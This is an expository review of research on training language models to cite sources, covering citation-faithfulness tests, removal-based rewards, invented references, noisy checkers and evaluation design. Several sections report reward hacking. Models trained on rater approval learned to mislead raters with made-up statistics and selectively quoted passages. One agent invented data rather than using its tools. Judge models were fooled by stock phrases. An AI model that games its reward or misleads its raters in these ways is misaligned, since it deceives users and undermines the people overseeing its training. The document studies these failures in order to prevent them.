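
The agents did about as badly as the model they came from. Rates on RAGTruth are much lower for every model, perhaps because its passages are web pages instead of Wikipedia articles, or because its answers are longer. A rate from one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how a model cites elsewhere.

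The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, which is large compared with the starting rates. On Natural Questions, a 7-point drop would have halved the base model's rate, and on RAGTruth it was impossible because the rate started below 7 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Search-R1 on Natural Questions runs from a 6.9-point improvement to a 4.2-point worsening. Training on answers evidently didn't eliminate the problem, but it could have reduced it by a third without the experiment detecting the change.

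R-Search scored worse than the base model on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 points. When Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in unrelated passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer, the difference was not significant on any dataset. These results are weak evidence that R-Search's training did harm.

Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages, chosen by a keyword search, and asked for a single reply. This kept the evidence constant, but the agents had learned to choose their own searches and read the results over several turns. The experiment therefore doesn't test how agents use the results of their own searches. An agent may search because it doesn't know the answer, and then rely heavily on what it finds, or it may search to confirm what it already believes.

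The format may also have led Search-R1 to decline questions for which it would normally have searched again. It declined 42 per cent of the Natural Questions, compared with 30 per cent for the base model, so the models' rates come from somewhat different sets of questions. The comparison also lacked a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra training.

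### What a moved citation means

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of their results, that a model citing the altered passage could be following instructions clumsily. They had told the models to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the claim's planted words. They haven't checked by hand how many cases fit this reading.

A moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have taken the answer from the article about Ledger and then attached the citation by matching words. A model that answers from memory but is good at finding supporting passages would pass the test. The 14.0 per cent measures how often a few words redirect a citation, and the share of post-rationalized citations could be higher or lower.

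An experiment on one model's internals suggests that answering a question and citing a source are partly separate processes. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B the same simple questions twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's likelihood of starting a citation.

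Much of the effect on whether the model cited a document came from an early match between a name in the document and the same name in the question, such as "Uganda". The model's internal state at the answer was not among the most decisive parts, although one would expect it to be central if the model cites a document because it used it. Strengthening the parts that favoured citing restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. The detailed analysis covers one model and one form of question, so longer answers may work differently.

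### Changing the fact

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answer came from the retrieved passages, rather than checking its citations. They found a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a year, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that reported the false number had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had used its memory.

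Across six small models, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims came from memory. The rate was 8.2 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which Khan and Bhuyan used as their base model. In the four larger models, between 89 and 100 per cent of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages.

Small choices in editing the passages changed the results a lot. Abbas and colleagues at first forgot to replace the number in the passages' titles, where the model could still read it, and measured a rate of 18.7 per cent instead of 8.2. The rate was 4.6 per cent when they moved dates by two to five years and 16.3 per cent when they moved them by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smaller changes give a better estimate of how often the model ignores its sources.

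In about a quarter of cases, one of the tested models, Qwen2.5-14B, gave both the number in the passages and the number it had learned in training, and warned that the source might be wrong. This is more useful than giving either number alone.

### Rewarding dependence

A developer can also measure dependence by deleting text and seeing what happens to the model's probabilities. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned this into a reward that needs neither human ratings nor a judge model. Let $r$ be a statement in the answer, $C$ all the text the model was given, and $E$ the part it cites. The reward has two components:

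$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

The drop measures how far the statement's log-probability falls when the cited text is removed. The hold measures how close the log-probability stays to its original value when only the cited text remains. A citation should score well on the drop if the model needs the text, and on the hold if the text is enough on its own.

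Suppose a model states that Halden's revenue grew by 12.5 per cent and cites page 41 of the annual report. The statement has a log-probability of −10 with the whole report, −18 without page 41, and −11 with page 41 alone. The drop is $-10-(-18)=8$, so removing the page makes the statement about 3,000 times less likely. The hold is $-11-(-10)=-1$, so the statement is only about 2.7 times less likely with the page alone than with the whole report. The reward is the sum of the drop and the hold, 7.

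The term for the full text cancels in this sum:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E) = -11-(-18) = 7$$

This creates an incentive to cite too much. If the model cited the entire report, the log-probability would be −10 with the cited text and about −18 with everything removed, assuming that only page 41 helped much. The reward would be 8, higher than for citing the right page. Chuang and colleagues therefore reject any set of citations longer than 384 tokens, unless it is a single sentence.

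They started with LongCite-8B, a model already trained to cite individual sentences from long documents. For each statement, the model proposed ten sets of citations, and the software kept the one with the highest reward. To make the model itself cite better, they then trained it on 2,000 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair contained the same statements, but one had the original citations and the other had the selected ones.

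| Method | Average citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 |
| Selecting the best of ten | 77.5 |
| Training on pairs | 77.9 |
| Training, then selecting | 79.1 |

The full gain is 5.3 points in citation F1, which combines citation recall and precision, on LongBench-Cite, a collection of five tasks involving long documents. GPT-4o graded how well the cited sentences supported each statement, so the benchmark measures support, not whether the model used the sentences. Selection changes the citations but not the statements, so the method improved the citations but couldn't have made those answers depend more on the documents.

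Even with the limit on length, the training tended to produce longer citations, so Chuang and colleagues padded the shorter citation in each pair with random nearby sentences. Training with this padding raised the F1 from 64.1 to 71.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Without the padding, the citations became almost twice as long as the original ones and the F1 fell to 60.5.

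A removal-based reward can also influence the statements themselves. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) rewards a whole response according to how much its log-probability falls when the most important document is removed, and combines this with external signals. This encourages answers that depend on the documents, but it could also favour wording that is likely only when the document is present over a plain statement of the same fact.

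### Two sources that say the same thing

Deleting a source to test whether the model uses it is misleading when another source states the same fact. Suppose Halden's press release repeats the sentence from page 41, and the model gives the statement a log-probability of −10 with both copies, −11 with either one alone, and −18 with neither. Deleting one copy lowers the log-probability by only 1, although deleting both lowers it by 8.

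| Cited text | Log-probability without it | Log-probability with it alone | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | −11 | −11 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Both copies | −18 | −10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| An unrelated page | −10 | −18 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

A good citation to one copy scores hardly better on the drop alone than a citation to an unrelated page. The hold separates them clearly, which is a good reason to use both components. But the combined reward strongly favours citing both copies, though a reader needs only one.

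*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) notes that testing an input's importance by removing it gives an underestimate when other inputs contain the same information. This problem is likely to be common, because a search system looks for relevant passages and will often return several versions of the same fact, a pattern the paper also describes.

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) discusses the same difficulty for training data, where two owners of nearly identical works would both get almost no credit. It recommends *Shapley values*, which average what a source adds to every possible combination of the others. In the Halden example, one copy adds 7 when the other is absent and 1 when it is present, so each gets 4. This divides credit more fairly, but the number of combinations doubles with each added source. Five passages have 32 combinations and twenty have more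 than a million, so a training system would have to estimate the values from a sample of them.

### Facts the model already knows

A model that can name the capital of Germany from memory will write "Berlin" with or without a document. Suppose the log-probability is −0.1 with the right page and −0.2 without it. Citing the page then earns 0.1, and citing nothing earns −0.1. Random variation in the probabilities could easily hide such a small difference, but the reward still favours the citation, so it can't teach the model to leave the citation out when it answered from memory.

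The low score doesn't prove that the model ignored the page either, because deletion measures whether the model needed a passage, and a model can use a passage it doesn't need. Abbas and colleagues identified 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages. When they changed the passages, the model followed the changed text in 191 cases and repeated the number it had memorized in 29, so it usually relied on the text even though it could answer without it.

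Abbas and colleagues also tried using their own versions of the drop and the hold to detect remembered claims. Given one remembered claim and one taken from the passages, the drop would pick out the remembered one about 59 per cent of the time and the hold about 67 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The best method compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the position of the disputed number, and reached 79 per cent. Even that was not accurate enough to make flagging worthwhile, because remembered claims are so rare that most flags would be false alarms.

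A developer could instead train a model to label answers that come from its memory. *GRACE* (2026) rewards a model for quoting the relevant evidence if the retrieved text is sufficient. If it isn't, the model has to label its answer as coming from its own knowledge and warn that it may be wrong. The answer after that label earns no points, so the model isn't encouraged to rely on memory. However, the correct label depends on whether the text contains enough evidence, so when the answer is in both the text and the model's memory, the model can still earn the reward by answering from memory and then finding a quotation to support it.

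Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test during training. The software would plant some of the model's words in an uncited passage, have the model answer again, and deduct points if the citation moved. The test requires no judge model, and it would still work for facts the model already knows because it doesn't rely on a fall in probability. But each check would need an extra answer, and nobody has reported a training run with it. It would also teach the model only to resist planted words, which the model could do by matching claims to passages more carefully while still answering from memory.

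### Does it matter which source the model used?

A reader who finds the sentence about 12.5 per cent on page 41 has confirmed what the report says, however the model arrived at its answer. On this view, users need sources that support the answer, and faithfulness (whether the model used those sources) is a question for researchers. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) make a similar division between *corroborative* attribution, which finds a source that supports an output, and *contributive* attribution, which finds one that influenced it. They consider corroboration sufficient for question answering and fact-checking, but think that debugging a model or checking what it has memorized requires both.

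This is a good argument when someone reads the source and the collection of sources is sound. For fact-checking, Worledge and colleagues assume that the sources are up to date, trustworthy and free of contradictions. Under those conditions, one supporting passage is enough to confirm a claim.

Answering from memory and then finding a citation fails when the sources disagree. Suppose Halden later corrects its 2025 revenue from $540 million to $530 million, which reduces the growth rate from 12.5 to 10.4 per cent, and the search returns both the original report and the correction. A model that answers 12.5 per cent from memory only has to find a page that agrees, so it can cite the original report. A reader who checks the citation will find full support for an outdated figure. A model that works from the documents could also choose the wrong figure, but it would at least have a reason to compare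 them.

Faithfulness also matters when readers don't check citations, because an unchecked citation should reassure them only if the model relied on the source. Many people take a citation as a sign that the model looked something up, and van Dort and Heuss are especially concerned about users who lack the expertise to judge the source themselves.

Whether a model uses its sources also matters to the people who run the system, because when they replace an outdated document they expect the answers to change, and an answer from memory won't. Abbas and colleagues' test imitates this situation by having the model repeat the old number and cite a passage that now gives a different one. A careful reader would notice the conflict, but the four entailment models they tried did little better than chance at telling these claims from the ones that matched the passages. Abbas and colleagues say this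 is because a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits ordinary post-rationalization, but in this test the source no longer agreed, so the entailment models had also missed a plain contradiction between two numbers.

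## Can bad evidence still earn the reward?

Bad evidence sometimes passes the check that determines the reward. GopherCite's raters accepted false claims that had supporting quotations, and AgentScope's model skipped its tools and invented data when only its analysis earned points. A citation the model found after settling on its answer can also earn as much as one it relied on to reach the answer. In these cases, the check measured something other than what the developer cared about. A check can also pass evidence that doesn't meet its own standard, as when a rater believes a made-up statistic or a program accepts a reference to a work that doesn't exist.

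### Does training teach models to invent references?

A model may invent a reference because it can't recall a real one, or because its training favoured answers that look well sourced. An invented reference looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't look it up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate these explanations. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before querying any model.

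The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. Each field has 100 questions of each of three kinds:

- *Known-real* questions ask for a well-known source, such as a Supreme Court decision that at least 100 later documents cite.
- *Obscure-but-real* questions ask for a source that exists but has only 2 to 49 citations, so a model has probably not memorized it.
- *Unanswerable* questions ask for a source that doesn't exist. Naboulsi searched four catalogues for similar titles and dropped any question that produced a close match.

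A model that hasn't memorized the source can't give a correct citation for either an obscure or an unanswerable question. If ignorance were the only reason models invent citations, the model should behave about the same on both. Naboulsi predicted that if training encourages invention, invented citations would rise most steeply on the obscure questions.

To measure the effect of training, Naboulsi compared versions of the same model. A *base model* has only learned to continue text, while a *post-trained* one has also gone through stages such as imitation and preference training. The comparison used a base model and three later stages from each of three open-weight families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion.

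These twelve models, or checkpoints, answered every question under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers. One prompt contained only the question. Another also asked for at least two academic citations. A third told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than citing wrongly. The last didn't mention sources and asked for a thorough answer of several paragraphs.

A program looked up the citations in five catalogues, and a judge model with web search examined the ones the program couldn't confirm. A citation that gave the wrong year for a real work counted as real, but one that paired a real title with another work's authors counted as invented, because no such work exists. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation.

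| Models | Question only | Asked for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 checkpoints: base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| 12 checkpoints: post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |
| 15 checkpoints: base | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 points |
| 15 checkpoints: post-trained | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 points |

Among the original twelve checkpoints, the effect of asking for citations on the rate differed between the two groups by 47.8 percentage points. This difference, called an *interaction*, fell to 41.5 points when Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints. It was large in all three fields.

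The base models mostly ignored the request for sources, so the fall among them doesn't show that they are more honest. The OLMo 2 base model cited something in only 5 per cent of all its answers, compared with 76 per cent for the final version. Qwen2.5-72B, the one base model among the three additions, behaved like a post-trained model. Its rate of answers with invented citations rose from 47.8 to 71.7 per cent when the prompt asked for sources, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. The rise in the post-trained models is therefore more dependable than the fall in the base models.

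Longer answers have more room for citations, which could explain some of the rise, but the request for citations also had an effect beyond length. When the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, the twelve-checkpoint rate for post-trained models was 28.4 points lower than when it asked for citations.

These figures include a correction to the registered analysis, which had accepted every catalogue match as a real work. A hand check of 20 matches found only 12 correct, so Naboulsi had the judge model re-examine 6,852 matches. Without the correction, the twelve-checkpoint interaction is 33.5 points and the gap between the two prompts is 12.6 points. Both results hold with or without the correction, but their size depends a lot on how carefully the references are checked.

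### The prediction that failed

On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8 per cent in the base models to 56.7 per cent in the final ones. Contrary to the prediction, this rise was not significantly steeper than on the well-known questions. With each stage of training, the odds of an invented citation grew 1.09 times as fast on obscure questions as on well-known ones (95 per cent confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21, where 1 means no difference).

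The twelve-checkpoint study had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance rose to 83 per cent and the estimate moved to 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction. Both chances are lower under the stricter threshold Naboulsi used to account for testing several hypotheses. The second result is still reasonable evidence against a strong concentration on obscure questions.

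The timing also fits poorly with the reward-hacking explanation. The odds of an invented citation were about 10 times as high as in the base models after the imitation stage. They rose to 17 times as high after preference training and stayed there in the final stage. Imitation training offers no reward to exploit, so most of the rise must have another immediate cause. The example answers may have taught the model that good answers have references without teaching it which references exist. However, some of those examples could have come from models that had been trained on rewards.

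### Paying for the number of citations

Naboulsi also tested whether a carelessly designed reward would favour the post-trained models. A small preference model scored answers on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and whether the author names and the journals or courts looked plausible. It had no data on whether the cited works existed. After training on answers from the Tülu 3 models, it scored the final OLMo 2 model's answer higher than the base model's 86 per cent of the time.

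Nearly all of this preference came from the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the rate fell to 52 per cent, where 50 would mean no preference. Naboulsi added this comparison after seeing the data, and it is weak evidence because 856 of the 904 pairs were ties. It doesn't support the idea that the preference model favoured answers because of convincing names and formats.

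Rewarding citation count is an obvious mistake, but a developer can do it by accident. If raters like answers with references and rarely check them, a reward model can learn to reward the number of references. Naboulsi built the preference model for this experiment, so the results show what such a reward would favour, not what the rewards used to train Tülu 3 or OLMo 2 favoured.

An answer with more citations is also more likely to contain an invented one, even if the model is no more careless with each. If each citation independently has a 40 per cent chance of being invented, an answer with one citation has a 40 per cent chance of containing an invented one, and an answer with two has a 64 per cent chance. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the fifteen-checkpoint interaction fell from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28, so some of the effect comes from citing more. The adjusted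 figure doesn't show exactly how much, because asking for citations itself raises their number.

Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven". The main rival explanation is instruction-following. Post-trained models are better at doing what a prompt asks, and a model that has to supply two citations but can't look anything up will often make them up, even if its training never rewarded invention. The long-answer prompt rules out length as the whole explanation but can't rule out instruction-following. To decide between instruction-following and the reward, someone would have to train copies of one model with different rewards, such as one for any citation and one only for citations that exist.

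Instruction-following seems to me the simpler explanation of these data, given how much of the rise came with imitation. The distinction matters little to the person who receives the answer, but it matters a good deal to a developer, because removing a faulty reward won't help much if the model invents references whenever a prompt requires them. Changing the prompt might help, since 32 per cent of answers contained a citation under the prompt that welcomed uncertainty, compared with 68 per cent when the prompt contained only the question.

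### Newer models invent fewer references

Naboulsi's models are small by current standards and answered without web search, so Naboulsi makes no claim about the leading commercial systems. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One was from Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews in 2023 and found that 55 per cent of its citations were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, "though some models still do".

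Queen and Zou class this finding as expired, meaning that a fitted trend across the models puts the remaining effect at no more than a fifth of the original. A finding can meet this definition even if the effect remains strong in individual models. The trend also doesn't establish why the effect shrank. Better recall, more cautious training and training against invented references could each have contributed.

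Nature reported the analysis in November 2026. The analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review, according to UA.News' summary of the Nature report, *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, warned that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more researchers use language models, including older ones.

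A German radio report, Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln*, describes a PNAS study that found an increase in fake references. A team from the United States and Finland examined the references in half a million articles published between January 2023 and March 2026 and found more than 1,100 that were probably fake, or roughly one for every 450 articles. The two trends are compatible, because the number of fake references in print depends on how often each model invents one, how many people use these models, and how carefully they check the references.

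A model can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives results on research questions for two models that their developers have since replaced. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors fell from 38.6 to 7 per cent, but its rate of claims unsupported by the cited content fell only from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search had a reference error rate of 6.4 per cent and an unsupported claim rate of 51.6 per cent.

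Checking that a source exists is also difficult when the model can cite anything ever published. DR Tulu's software gets an exact answer by comparing an ID with the passages it has just retrieved. Naboulsi's program had to search incomplete catalogues, and its verdicts agreed with human labels on only 46 per cent of 50 citations. Adding the judge model raised this to 96 per cent, but the sample contained so few fakes that calling every citation real would have scored 88 per cent. On a harder sample, the full system found 78 per cent of the invented citations. A developer who can restrict citations to a fixed collection avoids most of this problem.

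Another possible remedy is to use the model's internal states to detect invented citations. Naboulsi trained a simple detector on those of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Given one invented and one real citation from questions it hadn't trained on, the detector would pick out the invented one about 89 per cent of the time. A detector trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than guessing, so a developer would need labelled examples of invented citations to build a useful detector.

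### Evidence that misleads a rater

Human raters can catch problems that a catalogue can't, but a model trained on their approval may learn what they tend to miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models that are now well out of date.

The main task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. Raters saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a second task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write their own tests.

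Wen and colleagues first trained each model to imitate examples and then used reinforcement learning. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a trial.

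| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved the trained models' answers more often, although the models had hardly become more accurate. In the first row, raters ended up wrong 58.5 per cent of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

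Between 71 and 90 per cent of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes with the trained model, so a few gullible raters can't explain the increase. The raters didn't put in less effort either, since on QuALITY they used the full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

The models already invented evidence before reinforcement learning, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, it was more persuasive. In one argument about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and a rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In other cases, the model picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. This kind of evidence is harder to catch because a rater who checks the passage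 will find the fragment there.

GopherCite's exact-quotation rule would block invented quotations but not misleading excerpts from real text. To catch those, a rater needs more of the surrounding text, more time, or an opponent who points out what the model left out.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong. This supports combining an evidence reward with a check on the answer wherever a reference answer exists, as Zhang and colleagues did when they gave no reward for wrong answers. The result is less helpful for open research questions, where a developer may have only human approval to judge answers by.

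Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal states. It had been almost perfect at finding faults that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but it was little better than guessing at catching the misleading answers that came from ordinary training.

Because raters had only three minutes, these results are most relevant to hurried raters. But the first reward model learned from people who had no time limit, and training against it still produced the largest rise in rater errors on QuALITY. Careful labels alone evidently didn't protect the reward model from exploitation.

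### Links that few people open

A rater or user who never opens a citation can respond only to its presence. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, measured how much that presence affects trust. They asked 303 people to put ten questions of their choice to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

The software gave each participant answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some participants received valid citations, which were Google results for the chatbot's answer, while others received random ones taken from other participants' questions. The citations appeared as small numbers, and moving the mouse over a number showed a web address.

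Readers' average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant, so extra citations did little to raise readers' trust, unlike the scores from Naboulsi's preference model.

Ding and colleagues report that both valid and random citations raised trust. In their regression, a valid citation raised it by 0.39 points, and a random one by 0.27 points less, or only about 0.13 points. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The benefit of a valid citation is still fairly clear, but that of a random one could easily be weaker than the paper suggests.

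Participants checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10 per cent. Checking meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. Participants could have spotted a link to a completely unrelated site this way, but not whether the page supported the answer. They must have read the sources for an even smaller share of answers.

People gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked, but Ding and colleagues suggest they may have been more likely to check answers they already doubted, so this doesn't show that checking reduced trust. Answers with random citations that people had checked averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. After finding a random link, people also didn't trust later answers noticeably less.

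If a developer trained a model on ratings like these, a worthless citation could earn a reward on average. Suppose that it raises a rating by 0.4 points when nobody checks it and lowers the rating by 2 points when somebody does. If raters check one citation in ten, adding it gains

$$0.9 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.16$$

points. It stops paying only when raters check more than one in six, or when the penalty for a bad citation exceeds 3.6 points. WebGPT's labelers had to mark which claims their references supported, and GopherCite's raters saw the quotation beside the claim. Both designs cost more than a quick preference, but they make it much harder to give credit for a citation without looking at it.

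### Checkers that make mistakes

An automatic checker examines every citation but misjudges some. A *false acceptance* rewards bad evidence, and a *false rejection* withholds the reward from good evidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how these errors affect training.

Let $\rho_0$ be the share of bad answers that the checker accepts and $\rho_1$ the share of good answers that it rejects. If $R^*$ is the reward an answer deserves, either 0 or 1, the average reward it receives is

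$$E[\tilde R \mid R^*] = (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)R^* + \rho_0$$

Suppose a checker of citations to Halden's reports accepts 20 per cent of bad citations and rejects 10 per cent of good ones. If an accepted citation earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, good citations earn 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.2. Training can still learn from this gap of 0.7, though a perfect checker would give a gap of 1. If the two error rates added up to 100 per cent, the gap would disappear.

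The rewards also become less trustworthy when good citations are rare. Here is what the same checker does with 100 citations, of which 30 are good:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 good citations | 27 | 3 |
| 70 bad citations | 14 | 56 |

About a third of the 41 rewards go to bad citations, and the average reward is 0.41 although only 30 of the 100 citations deserve one. If only 10 of the 100 were good, 9 good and 18 bad citations would pass, so two thirds of the rewards would go to bad ones. Rewards are therefore least reliable on hard questions, where fewer citations are good.

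In GRPO, false acceptances can reinforce bad answers when the model should learn nothing. If all eight answers in a group are bad, a perfect checker gives each 0 and the model learns nothing. This checker would accept at least one of them in 83 per cent of such groups, and training would reinforce it. When the errors are random, the effects of these false acceptances roughly cancel out over many questions. False rejections can prevent the model from learning when it should. If the only good answer in a group fails the check and no bad one passes, the model learns nothing from the good answer.

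Real error rates can be high. Cai and colleagues cite earlier research in which judge models accepted between 35 and 66.8 per cent of wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". Rule-based checkers have the opposite weakness of rejecting correct answers. In one mathematics dataset, more than 38 per cent of the answers that such a checker marked wrong were right. That figure is a share of the rejected answers, whereas $\rho_1$ is a share of the correct ones.

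### Correcting for known errors

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The first replaces each observed reward $\tilde R$ with

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

With the Halden checker, an accepted citation now earns 1.14 and a rejected one −0.29. A good citation averages $0.9 \times 1.14 - 0.1 \times 0.29$, which is 1, and a bad one averages 0, so the correction restores the right rewards on average. But the individual rewards are more extreme and can make training unstable when the error rates are high.

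Standard GRPO would cancel this correction, because rewards of 1.14 and −0.29 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards in place of the advantages.

Their second correction needs only the false rejection rate, $\rho_1$. It weights an accepted answer by $\rho_1$ and a rejected one by $\rho_1-1$, which here are 0.1 and −0.9. A good citation then averages 0 and a bad one −0.7, so training leaves good citations alone and makes bad ones less likely. Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improved training on mathematics problems, and that the second was more stable when the checker made many errors.

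The false rejection rate can be estimated during training by having a second checker re-examine some of the rejected answers. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 270 answers and rejects 730. A small judge model re-examines a random 73 of the rejected answers and finds that 3 are correct. That suggests the first checker wrongly rejected about 30 answers, or 10 per cent of the 300 correct ones. The estimate assumes that all 270 accepted answers are correct and that the judge is right about the 3 it reversed. The first assumption may be reasonable if the first checker strictly compares numbers, but it would be risky if that checker judges citations.

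The mathematics also assumes that every bad answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that the Halden checker accepts 5 per cent of citations to unrelated pages but 95 per cent of citations to the right sentence in the wrong year's report. If one bad citation in six is to the wrong year's report, the overall false acceptance rate is still 20 per cent. But a wrong-year citation earns 0.95 on average, more than the 0.9 for a good one, so training will make such citations more common and the overall rate will climb towards 95 per cent.

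Neither correction would fix this, because both still treat an accepted answer as better than a rejected one. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that errors can depend on an answer's content, and report that the corrections still worked in tests that broke their assumption. But errors are harder to correct when a model keeps searching for whatever the checker accepts than when they follow a fixed pattern. In that case, the developer has to repair the checker itself, for instance by having it compare the year in the report with the year in the question.

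A checker's behaviour can also change during a long run. In Naboulsi's study, the judge model labelled 37 per cent of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated, then 49 per cent of the next 7,500 and 50 per cent of the rest, although the mix of citations had barely changed. The judge at first searched less when the shift began, but the rate stayed high after its searching recovered. Naboulsi never found the cause, and tests showed no sign that the shift affected some training stages more than others.

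In a training run, such a shift would lower the citation score even if the model's citations were as good as before. Naboulsi had 500 of the earlier citations judged again and found that about one verdict in six changed. A developer could guard against this in a similar way, by having the checker regrade the same hand-checked citations at intervals. The developer would need to add new examples as training goes on, since the errors that matter most are those the model has only recently learned to make.

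## How should such training be evaluated?

A checker that accepts citations to the wrong year's report causes more trouble if the developer also uses it to test the finished model. Suppose the checker accepts all such citations and rejects all citations to unrelated pages. The table shows 100 of a model's citations before and after training.

| | Right page | Wrong year | Unrelated page | Checker's score | True score |
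|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| After training | 60 | 35 | 5 | 95 | 60 |

The test shows a gain of 25 points, although the model cites the right page no more often than before.

Milder overlaps between reward and test are common. Huang and colleagues rewarded support and relevance, then reported citation recall and precision, which measure the same two things. Their results are good evidence that the model learned what it was rewarded for, but weaker evidence that a reader would find the citations more useful. Training can improve a rewarded measure much more than the quality it is meant to track. In Wen and colleagues' study, training increased raters' approval but hardly improved accuracy.

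The simplest improvement is to evaluate the model with a different judge from the one that supplied the training reward. Chuang and colleagues computed their reward from the model's own probabilities and had GPT-4o grade the resulting citations, so the model could not learn GPT-4o's weaknesses during training. Two judge models can still make the same mistakes, so people should also check a sample of the verdicts, including some on the trained model's answers. The test questions and documents should not appear in the training data. The model should also take the same test before training, since a score of 80 per cent afterwards is little evidence that training helped if the model already scored 79.

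A test should also come with a *detection limit*, the smallest difference that it would probably notice. Suppose two models answer the same $n$ questions, and exactly one of them succeeds on a share $d$ of these. The difference that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is roughly

$$2.8\sqrt{d/n}$$

If $d$ is 20 per cent, the limit is about 12.5 percentage points with 100 questions and 4 points with 1,000. A developer who finds "no significant loss of accuracy" on 100 questions could easily have missed a loss of 10 points. Khan and Bhuyan stated their limit, so readers know how large an improvement could have gone undetected.

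### Scoring the answer and the evidence together

Much of today's automatic citation scoring derives from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). ALCE uses an entailment model to compute citation recall and precision on ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI, the three datasets that Huang and colleagues later used. Among newer tests, LongBench-Cite requires citations to individual sentences in long documents, and others require the model to mark the evidence on an image of the page.

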